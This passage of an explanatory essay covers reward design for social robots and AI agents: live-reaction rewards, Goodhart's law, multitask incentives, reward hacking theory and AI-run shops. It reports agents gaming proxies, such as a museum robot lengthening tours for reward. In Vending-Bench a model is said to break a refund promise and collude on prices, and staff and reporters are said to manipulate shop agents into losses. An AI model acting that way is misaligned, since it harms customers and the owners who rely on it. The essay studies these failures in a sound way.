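The raters may also be right to value qualities the designer left out. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of AI models that people talk to, 18.8% of complaints were about stilted conversation, such as scripted replies and poor turn-taking, and 11.3% were about models that looped, stalled or didn't respond. Benchmarks mostly reward correct answers and clear speech, so they miss many of these problems. A designer who dismissed these complaints because the answers were correct would be defining the objective too narrowly.

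Finally, the function may fit all the behaviour that people rated and still fail on behaviour they never saw. The function for people who ordered alone from the robot bartender contains only the number of turns the robot took, with a negative weight. If the average and spread for all orders also hold for these people, the function predicts a rating of 9.8 out of 10 for a robot that ignores its customer completely. Nobody in the study would have rated such a robot that highly, but the function was fitted without any ratings of a robot that stayed silent and served nothing.

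Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. More judgements do help in this case, provided that people keep judging the agent's current behaviour.

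The designer can distinguish these cases with a small experiment, which starts by showing new raters some behaviour that the function scores highly. If they dislike it, the function no longer predicts people's ratings. If they like it, the designer tells them what the experts or the kitchen records say and asks again. Raters who change their minds were missing a fact, and raters who don't are judging by a different standard. In the coding study, this would mean showing the programmers the experts' answers and seeing how many still agreed with the assistant. It would also help to find out whether they had agreed because the assistant told them what they wanted to hear.

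## Using people's live reactions as the reward

A rating after the meal comes too late for the robot to fix a diner's cold soup. Diners also react while the robot serves them, and a designer can use those reactions as a reward so that the robot adjusts before the diners leave.

People give some feedback deliberately, such as telling a robot that it is "too close". Other reactions, such as a frown, a glance towards the kitchen or walking out, become feedback only because the designer treats them that way. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls a reaction implicit feedback if the person isn't trying to communicate with the agent. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort, since people react anyway. Deliberate feedback does take effort, and *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Gunes and Churamani, 2023)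 notes that people praise robots more than they criticise them, sometimes ignore mistakes, and may comment less often over time.

A diner who says "too close" tells the robot what to change. A frown is harder to interpret because the diner may be reacting to the robot, the soup or a companion's story. Reactions are also hard to match to their causes because people often react a little late, or wince before anything has spilled.

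### Rewarding machines for smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour. Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In an earlier version of the objection, which Hibbard (2003) quoted on a mailing list, the machine made quintillions of tiny mannequins.

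Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. But a machine can tell two things apart and still get the same reward for both. Suppose its training photos show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no tiny smileys. The photos fit both the rule "human smiles are good" and a rule that also counts tiny smileys as good. How the machine generalises determines which rule it learns, and becoming more intelligent later doesn't replace the rule that sets its reward.

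Hibbard also expected designers to build recognisers more accurate than any human, which would solve the smiley problem. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a detector that classifies every human face as Hibbard would. A weak machine could then get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could fix their faces in a permanent smile, which the detector would classify correctly even though nobody was any happier. This part seems right to the extent that the machine really has such powers. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the smiley argument but admitted a different error: the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

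A robot waiter rewarded for diners' smiles can't directly control their expressions, but it may be able to get smiles that have little to do with its service. It could tell jokes instead of fetching the bread, or spend its time at tables where people are already laughing.

### A robot waiter that learned from its customers

McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes (2022), in *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, tested spoken and facial feedback on a robot waiter. They first collected judgements from people online about how a robot should approach a customer, and used these to pre-train a policy for where to stand and how to move. Then 21 participants met four versions of the robot. One acted at random, one used only the pre-trained policy, and two kept learning, one from what participants said and the other from their facial expressions. According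 to the supplementary data, each version carried out four tasks. The researchers recorded speech and faces throughout, but each learning version used only its own kind of feedback.

Participants rated both learning versions as more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and their positioning as more appropriate. Gunes and Churamani report that participants liked the verbal version best and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they said. Gunes and Churamani conclude that facial expressions alone are insufficient for a task like this, and suggest combining the two rewards, which the study didn't try. But part of the verbal version's advantage came from the study's design, since no other version acted on what people said.

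The ratings are good evidence that people like a robot that responds to them, but weaker evidence that this robot learned to serve better. Four tasks gave it few chances to learn. The study also didn't include a robot that responded without learning, for example by stepping back when someone said "too close" without saving the correction. Such a robot might have received the same ratings. The study was also too short to show what happens after months of learning, when the novelty has gone and the robot has had time to learn what makes people smile regardless of how well it serves them.

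An agent that settles on whatever gets the best reaction will presumably repeat it to the same people, which may put them off. Gunes and Churamani describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a robot tutor learned which supportive remarks led to progress and positive reactions. People preferred a robot that varied its remarks, and they solved logic puzzles more efficiently with it.

### Learning what a reaction means

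Rewarding an agent when people smile assumes that a smile is a good sign. Cui and colleagues instead trained a model to interpret people's reactions, using a task in which the researchers knew what people wanted. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care how it did. Nobody told them that an agent might learn from their faces. A neural network learned to predict the points from people's facial and head movements shortly before and after each event. The researchers gave it no information about the game itself, so that designers could reuse it for other tasks.

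The signal is faint even to human observers. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the game disguised and tried to rank the three events by their value. Their average score on Kendall's τ was 0.21, where 1 is the correct order, −1 is the reverse and random guessing averages 0. Only one of the six did clearly better than chance. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi inferred from their faces which events were good, and did better than a random policy in nine cases. Beating a random policy is a weak test, but the network also transferred to a robot arm that sorted rubbish. Averaged over all viewers, its ranking of eight attempts had a τ of 0.70.

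This method needs a training task with a known reward. A restaurant owner could pay people to watch a robot waiter and give them a bonus for each order it gets right, but the owner would have to decide in advance that correct orders are what matters. The observers in the experiment also had nothing to do except watch, whereas diners mostly look at their food and each other.

Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, proposes a single reward for all social robots, based on the emotional signals that people seem to recognise from birth. At each moment the reward is

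r = k_face (w_face · x_face) + k_voice (w_voice · x_voice)

Each x lists how strongly software detects each emotion, each w lists the values assigned to those emotions, and each k sets how much the face or voice counts. The designer assigns these values, so they still have to decide, for instance, whether surprise is good.

Kingsford tested the function on 437 ten-second YouTube clips, including debates, interviews and people crying. Its scores correlated at .49 with people's ratings of how desirable it would be for a robot to have caused each scene. By the calculation used earlier for tips, it would pick the better of two clips about 66% of the time. Its worst mistakes were on neutral scenes in which people were highly aroused, which it often took for fear or anger, so it might penalize a waiter for serving a lively table. Because of COVID restrictions, Kingsford couldn't test it on people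 meeting a robot. He also recommends using it to compare robots, but a robot trained on the function would score well even if it had learned to exploit the function's mistakes.

People's reactions outside the laboratory can mislead a robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 39 interactions with 49 people. They programmed it to make occasional errors, such as not putting a cup under the machine. People laughed at 35% of the 43 errors. They may have laughed partly because the robot corrected its programmed errors and they got their drinks. But a robot rewarded for laughter could have learned to keep leaving out the cup. People also reacted to their phones and to each other, especially in groups.

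A designer could train software to recognise the look people have when a robot makes a mistake. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed people watching videos of human and robot failures, along with videos without failures. For people it hadn't seen before, their best model was right 61% of the time with an ordinary camera and 66% with a camera worn around the neck. Always answering "no failure" would have been right about 58% of the time, because that share of the data came from the videos without failures. After training on 5% of one person's data, accuracy on the rest of that person's data rose to 79% with the ordinary camera and 85% with the neck camera. These last two figures may be too high, because the researchers picked the 5% at random, so the model had probably seen parts of the same reactions it was tested on.

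Even 85% accuracy is low when mistakes are rare. If the robot makes a mistake in one out of twenty moments, and the software is right 85% of the time whether or not there was a mistake, only 23% of its alarms are real. This fits the warning in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) that social signals without context can cause false positives. Instead of faces, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses the brain signals that people produce when they notice an error as part of a simulated robot arm's reward, but this requires electrodes, which few diners would wear.

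### The museum guide that gave longer tours

The fullest test of a reward based on live reactions took place at a museum in Lincoln, England, where a robot called Lindsey guides visitors around the archaeology gallery. Over an earlier 103-day period, Lindsey gave more than 2,300 tours, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) let the robot learn how to keep people interested.

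A neural network scored engagement from 0 to 1 about once a second, using the view from Lindsey's camera. In the paper's examples, a girl looking elsewhere scores low, a man photographing the robot scores medium and a man looking at the robot's screen scores high. The software averaged the scores over each action, such as describing an exhibit, and classed the average as low, medium or high. The reward was a random number from the matching third of the scale, so it averaged 1/6 for low engagement, 1/2 for medium and 5/6 for high.

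On the fixed tour, Lindsey showed the exhibits in a set order and visitors chose whether to hear more about each one. The learning robot chose both the order and whether to say more, taking into account the engagement it had just detected. It started with data from thousands of fixed tours, and its algorithm encouraged exploration by adding a bonus for actions it had rarely tried in a given situation. Learning began in December 2021 and lasted eight weeks. The researchers then went back to the fixed tour for two weeks to check whether any change was due to the new policy.

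During the learning phase, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than before, and the share of completed tours rose by about 30%. If that increase is relative to the earlier 18%, fewer than one tour in four was completed. Both figures fell back when the fixed tour returned. This is good evidence that the learned policy made tours longer, although two weeks is a short time to check.

But the camera detected less engagement during the learning phase than before or after it. The robot, rewarded for engagement, gave longer tours with less engagement per moment.

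Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that masks made engagement harder to detect after the museum reopened. Detected engagement was higher again during the two-week check, so masks can't fully explain the drop if visitors wore them just as much then. Visitors may have worn them less, since England ended its legal mask requirement for most indoor public places on 27 January 2022, shortly before the check began. Without a count of how many visitors wore masks, it's hard to say how much of the drop masks explain.

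Detected engagement could also have dropped without anyone becoming less interested. Suppose a keen visitor scores 0.8 at each of five exhibits, and a bored one scores 0.3 at the first exhibit and leaves. The average over all six exhibit visits is 0.72. If a better tour persuades the bored visitor to stay for four exhibits, still at 0.3, the average falls to 0.58. This drop occurs only if the average gives equal weight to each exhibit visit, rather than to each tour. The remaining possibility is that the robot did make tours duller, either by exploring poor choices or because a longer tour could earn as much reward as a more engaging one.

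### Adding up engagement or averaging it

Lindsey's reward is never negative, so every further action adds to the total, even if the visitor is bored. Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that this favours longer tours. On a tour with five exhibits, the robot can introduce the tour, then go to each exhibit, describe it and say more about it, which makes 16 actions. If the visitor's engagement is low throughout, the total reward is 16 × 1/6, or about 2.7. If a fascinated visitor leaves after the first description, the robot has taken only three actions and the total is 3 × 5/6, or 2.5. Discounting would reduce the reward for later actions, but it would still be positive.

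The obvious alternative is to reward the average engagement over the tour. Another is to subtract a fixed amount, here 0.5, from each engagement score before adding them up.

| Tour | Sum | Average | Sum after subtracting 0.5 from each score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 actions at 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 actions at 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 8 actions at 0.7 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The sum ranks the long, dull tour above the short, lively one. The average corrects this, but it also ranks the short tour above a long one that is nearly as lively. A robot rewarded with the average should end a tour as soon as the next exhibit is likely to be less engaging than the tour so far, even if the visitor would love it. Subtracting a fixed amount gives the most sensible order here. The designer has to choose this amount, because it stands for what a visitor's time is worth, which the camera can't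 measure.

Akalin and Loutfi describe R-learning, which maximises the average reward per step over the long run. For a museum guide, this average would include the gaps between tours. If new visitors are always waiting, the robot earns more by ending a dull tour and starting another. If nobody is waiting, it earns nothing between tours, so it again has a reason to keep a bored visitor.

The museum may still want longer tours. Visitors could leave whenever they liked, so the fact that they stayed is some evidence that they preferred the new tours. But exhibits seen and tours completed both measure length, which the reward favoured anyway, and nobody asked visitors whether they had enjoyed the tour or learned anything. It also isn't clear that the camera was useful as a source of reward, because a robot that earned one point per action, whatever people's faces showed, would also have had a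 reason to prolong tours. The researchers could test this by giving a robot that fixed reward, still letting it use the camera to choose its actions, and seeing whether its tours became just as long.

The same reward would be worse in a restaurant, where diners can't easily walk out before they get the bill. The camera would also be less informative. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025) points out that people who keep eye contact with a robot may count as highly engaged even if they feel uncomfortable or frustrated. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) notes that gaze can be less reliable when people are doing something else, as diners nearly always are. A couple absorbed in conversation would get a low score, and the robot could raise it by interrupting them.

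### Choosing which reaction to count

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards on a small robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the robot chose between slow, normal and fast speech, and between concise and detailed answers. A conversation succeeded under the first reward if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7, under the second if it ended with thanks or a farewell, and under the third if it had at least two turns.

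The robot kept a probability distribution over the success rate of each of the six ways of speaking. Before each conversation, it drew a random number from each distribution and used the way of speaking with the highest number. If the distributions started out uniform, a way of speaking that had succeeded in three out of five tries would have an estimated success rate of 57%, with enough uncertainty that the robot would still sometimes try the others.

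Each reward led the robot to favour different ways of speaking. Some of this may be due to differences between visitors, since the researchers tested the rewards on different floors or at different times. They also decided they couldn't fairly compare the learning robot with one that chose at random, because the random one ran mainly on holidays. So the study gives stronger evidence that the choice of reward matters than that learning improved the service.

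The definition of two turns can reward the robot for being unclear. When the robot greets a visitor, the visitor asks for the toilets, and the robot gives directions, the visitor has to speak again for the conversation to count. It is therefore a failure if the visitor understands the directions and hurries off, but a success if the visitor has to ask again because the robot spoke too fast.

Chatbot designers face the same choice when they learn from what users type next. The grading instructions in *WildReward* (2026), which describes how to train reward models on such messages, don't count a follow-up question as positive unless the user also shows positive emotion. That avoids rewarding a chatbot just for keeping people talking. But if a message is unclear, the grader may judge the chatbot's answer instead, giving a 4 out of 5 if it is good or a 1 if it is poor. The designer may then mistake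 the grader's opinion of the answer for the user's reaction.

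## Why a useful proxy fails when an agent pursues it

In the shopping mall, a second turn was a reasonable sign of a good conversation until a robot had a reason to produce second turns. Tips have the same weakness. They follow service a little in ordinary restaurants, so an owner might conclude that a robot that learns to earn better tips will learn to serve better. The case against this has four premises:

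1. In past behaviour, higher tips went with better service.
2. The robot searches for whatever raises tips, including things no waiter has tried.
3. Some of those things raise tips without improving the service.
4. The robot has limited time and attention, so whatever it spends on them it takes away from serving.

Pursuing tips can therefore make a robot serve diners worse, even if tips used to be a real sign of good service. It doesn't follow that this always happens.

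The studies of human waiters found only a weak correlation between tips and better service. Even a perfect correlation might not hold for an agent that can preset a 30% tip on the payment screen, if no waiter in the records controlled that screen.

Optimisation pressure means how hard and how widely an agent searches for behaviour that scores well. How widely the robot searches depends on its design. A robot that can only choose between two greetings won't discover anything alarming, but one that writes its own sentences, sets up the payment screen and shares what it learns with every branch of a chain will try far more.

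The experiments with sweets and credit-card logos leave little doubt that some behaviour raises tips without improving service. The premise that effort is limited fits a robot less well. Crouching beside a table takes time that the robot could spend fetching bread, but presetting a tip takes none. The argument still holds because a preset tip can also make the service itself worse, by making diners feel pressured. If a tactic takes no time and nobody minds it, the service stays as good as it was, and the only harm is that the owner can no longer judge the service from the tips.

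### Four forms of Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

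Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the robot tries hundreds of greetings and keeps the one that earned the most. That greeting is probably a little better than average, but the robot probably also used it at some unusually generous tables, so it will earn less later than the owner expects.

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches proxy values where the old relationship no longer holds. Between 10% and 25%, a larger tip may well mean a happier diner. A 90% tip more likely means the diner was drunk or pressed the wrong button, and a robot that looks for 90% tips may learn to show tired people a confusing screen. The same thing happens when a formula is too simple to hold outside the range of its data, like the one that predicted a rating of 9.8 for a robot bartender that ignored its customer.

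Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who raises students' grades by altering the grades directly. The robot's 30% preset works in much the same way.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Regular diners might notice that the robot brings free desserts to people whose finger hovers over "No tip", and start doing the same to get dessert. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect here, named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A tipped robot could similarly hide diners' umbrellas, then find them to earn the diners' gratitude.

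*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional form doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The complaint about breadth has some force here, because the preset is causal Goodhart if the robot counts as the owner's tool and adversarial if it counts as an agent with its own goal. But the distinctions help a designer choose a remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, because statistics can correct for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

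### How much service a high tip promises

The correction for noise is simple if tips and service follow a joint normal distribution. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

expected service = r × tip score

With r = .15, a behaviour that is 3 standard deviations better than average on tips will on average be only 0.45 standard deviations better on service. About one behaviour in 740 scores that high on tips, so the robot has to search a lot for a modest improvement. There is also about a 32% chance that the behaviour it finds gives worse service than average. (All this assumes that the correlation across the robot's possible behaviours is the same as the one across restaurant tables, which nobody has measured.)

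Under this formula, expected service keeps rising with the tip score, though slowly, so a harder search never lowers expected service. Ordinary noise therefore can't explain how pursuing a proxy lowers the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and target, or how often they differ by a very large amount. They call it weak Goodhart when optimising the proxy too far is useless for the target, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

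A proxy can correlate strongly with quality overall but fail at its highest scores. Suppose service has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the tip score equals service except that one behaviour in a thousand includes a trick, unrelated to service, that adds 10. Across all behaviours, tips and service correlate at .95. Behaviours with a tip score above 3 have an average service of 1.9, but nearly all those above 5 rely on the trick, and their average service is about 0. A robot that accepts any score above 3 therefore serves well on average, while one that accepts only scores above 5 serves no better than a robot that picks its behaviour at random, and worse if the trick also annoys diners.

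### When tips and service reward different efforts

Over thousands of meals, a robot can average out most of a proxy's noise but not its distortion, which is the gap between the behaviour the proxy rewards and the behaviour the target requires. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a performance measure. A short derivation shows how much damage distortion does by itself.

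Suppose the robot chooses a₁, its effort on service, and a₂, its effort on pressing people to tip. Together these form a vector a. The vector f lists what each unit of effort adds to the target, and g lists what it adds to the tip. Effort costs ½(a₁² + a₂²), or ½|a|², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. If b is the strength of the incentive, the robot maximises

b(g·a) − ½|a|²

where g·a means g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The maximum is at a = bg, so the robot divides its effort according to what pays in tips. After subtracting the cost of effort, the owner's gain is

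f·a − ½|a|² = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

The best strength is b = (f·g)/|g|², which gives a gain of (f·g)²/(2|g|²). A robot that pursued the target directly would choose a = f and produce a gain of ½|f|². The best incentive on tips therefore captures this share of what is possible:

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. If they point the same way, the share is 1. If they are at right angles, it is 0.

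Now suppose f = (1, −0.2), so service helps diners and pressure harms them slightly, and g = (0.6, 0.8), so pressure raises tips somewhat more than service does. The angle between f and g is about 64 degrees, and the share is about 19%.

| What the robot pursues | Effort on service | Effort on pressure | Benefit | Cost of effort | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
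| Tips, strength 0.44 (the best) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tips, strength 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| The target itself | 1 | −0.2 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Negative pressure here means less than the usual amount. At an incentive strength of 1, the owner would do better without the robot. Diners still benefit on balance, but the owner loses because the robot wastes effort pressing them. If each unit of pressure harmed diners by more than 0.75 instead of 0.2, f·g would be negative, and diners would be worse off at any incentive strength.

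Making tips more sensitive wouldn't help, because doubling both numbers in g strengthens the incentive without changing the angle. A second measure can change the angle. If the owner could also count complaints about pressure, and deducted 0.92 per unit of pressure, the combined proxy would be (0.6, −0.12). This points in the same direction as f, so the owner could capture the full gain. However, it is difficult to find a measure of pressure that the robot can't influence in some other way, such as by discouraging complaints.

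### Tasks that nobody measures

Sometimes no second measure exists. Contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that this is because the homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which no contract can measure.

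Their model assumes that the job is worthless if the contractor puts nothing into these unmeasured qualities. The contractor cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided, and is happy to work up to some limit, say 40 hours a week, without extra pay. On a fixed wage, the contractor works 40 hours, and the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture of speed and the unmeasured qualities. With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on courtesy, so the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best here, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

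The result is so stark because hours spent on one task replace hours on the other completely. They also give a formula for milder cases. If the measured task involves no noise, it comes to

best reward per unit = B₁ − kB₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much of the unmeasured task the agent gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose clearing a table quickly is worth 1 and a unit of courtesy is worth 2. If each quick clearing reduces courtesy by 0.3 units, the best reward is 0.4. If it reduces courtesy by 0.5 units, the best reward is zero, even though quick clearing is valuable and easy to measure. The tasks can also help each other. A robot that looks at its tables often will notice both empty plates and unhappy diners, so k is negative and the best reward is above 1.

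The fixed wage has no exact counterpart for a robot. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work, and do it decently, without a bonus. A robot that has learned everything from its reward will be courteous only when courtesy increases that reward. The advice makes more sense for a robot that learned good manners from human examples before the designer added a reward for tips. That robot may keep its manners if the reward is weak.

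Another of their results is easier to use. An employer with many tasks and two workers should give one worker the easily measured tasks and stronger incentives, and give the other worker the rest. A restaurant owner could have the robot carry plates, with a reward for speed and a penalty for breakages, and have a waiter on a fixed wage talk to the customers.

### Qualities the objective leaves out

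*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to the harm caused by leaving a few qualities out of an agent's objective. One of its examples is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the system's objective.

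The same numbers can describe a robot waiter. Suppose it has 100 units of attention to divide among speed, accuracy, courtesy and calm, and its score on each quality is the square root of the attention it gives that quality. The diners' benefit is the sum of the four scores, but the objective includes only speed and accuracy.

| Attention to speed, accuracy, courtesy, calm | What the objective counts | What diners get |
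| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 4, 46, 46 (at the start) | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot improves the service, because the service had been too slow and careless. An owner who checked halfway through would be pleased. The robot then continues past the best point and leaves diners worse off than at the start.

In this example the damage stops at 14.1, because attention can't fall below zero. In the theorem, the robot eventually pushes the total value below any level one cares to name. That requires several assumptions:

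- People want more of every quality, and the qualities compete for something limited, so the robot can always gain on one by giving up some of another.
- Pushing things too far in any direction ends up either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds if each further gain in speed is worth less, or costs more, than the last.
- At least one omitted quality can become bad enough to outweigh all the gains.
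- The robot pursues the same objective all the way to its limit.

The assumption that everything competes is doubtful in a restaurant. Saying "please" takes half a second, so a robot in a hurry gains almost nothing by dropping it. Safety is more worrying, because a robot can nearly always go faster by leaving less room around people, and a burn from hot soup can do more harm than much faster service does good. The assumption that the objective never changes holds only if the designer leaves it alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who revises it often enough can keep gaining.

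Adding the missing quality to the reward can also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give a little credit for a means as though it were part of the goal, and finds that even slight confusion between the two can cause severe misalignment. Suppose conversation tends to make diners happy, so the designer gives the robot 1 point for each minute of conversation and 50 points when a party leaves happy. After a party leaves, the table stays empty for two hours. A robot that talks to one party forever averages 1 point a minute. If it talks for t minutes and then lets the party go, it averages (t + 50)/(t + 120), which is always less than 1. The robot therefore earns the most by never bringing the bill. The agent in the paper's own example also stays at the intermediate goal, because reaching the final one commits it to a long wait.

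### When an agent can't game a proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). If the rooms differ in value, a proxy that counts them equally may or may not be hackable. It is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5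 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5) above the kitchen alone.

These safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 90% of days, scores 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The problem remains even when only policies that score near the top are considered.

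For any finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them somewhat differently from the true reward, so an owner choosing between twenty fixed routines could in principle use one. But the owner would need to know a good deal about the true reward to find it, and with only twenty routines, it may be just as easy to test them all on diners.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. Any reversal makes a proxy hackable, even one that no agent would ever find. In their example, a proxy for a dishwashing robot might badly undervalue solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately wrote imperfect proxies for several simulated environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.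 In some published cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed, so a good start is weak evidence of safety. Skalse and colleagues advise designers to use learned rewards for training in a controlled setting, then check the resulting policy before deploying it.

### Language models that run shops

Language models that run shops offer a rough test of these ideas. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let a version of the language model Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*. Claudius was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Profit doesn't measure honesty or customers' goodwill, so one might expect the agent to neglect both.

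Claudius, a Claude agent that ran a store, lost money by giving discounts and selling below cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that employees goaded the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", though the agent was good at finding suppliers.

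This doesn't refute the theory, because putting profit in an agent's instructions is different from training it on profit. Claudius was presumably generous because it had earlier been trained as a helpful assistant, and a bad sale didn't lead to retraining. The customers did more of the searching, by trying out ways to get a bargain. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal did this systematically to a vending agent and got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Newer models finally made a profit in the second phase of Anthropic's experiment, but The Decoder reports that they could still be manipulated and that such agents are often too friendly without strict guidelines.

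An agent behaved more as the theory predicts in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, which scores agents on their final bank balance. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise that balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. In a version with competing machines, it also agreed with rivals to keep prices high. A refund lowers the balance, and the score doesn't account for broken promises. However, the customers were software, the model had practically been told to be ruthless, and it might treat real people better.

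Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes Mona, an agent with full operational authority over a café in Stockholm, but the article appeared only weeks after the café opened, when novelty could account for much of the trade. Another agent, Luna, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 and was losing money fast by September, according to Slashdot.

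Luna, an AI store manager, made news in August for firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Software can record lateness much more easily than how a worker treats customers, so an AI manager could easily give lateness too much weight. But this worker's record would trouble most human managers too, and forgetting its own policy looks more like incompetence than single-minded pursuit of profit.

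Profit may not be the target. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If that is right, a widely reported dismissal may be worth more to the company than a month of good sales.

These shops therefore provide little evidence about what strong optimisation pressure would do to real customers. A better test would be to train an agent on a shop's profits for several months and compare how honestly it dealt with customers before and after.

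### Why firms get away with crude proxies

Firms use proxies all the time, which is odd if proxies are so dangerous. Salespeople work for commission, and American restaurants have relied on tips for generations without waiters sabotaging customers to earn them.

Many firms keep incentives weak where important qualities are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder. Managers of the company-owned restaurants, which were otherwise very similar, typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profits. Strong incentives do less harm with franchisees because a franchisee who ruins a restaurant's reputation bears the loss. A robot doesn't own anything, so its reward includes the restaurant's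 future only if a designer finds a way to put it in.

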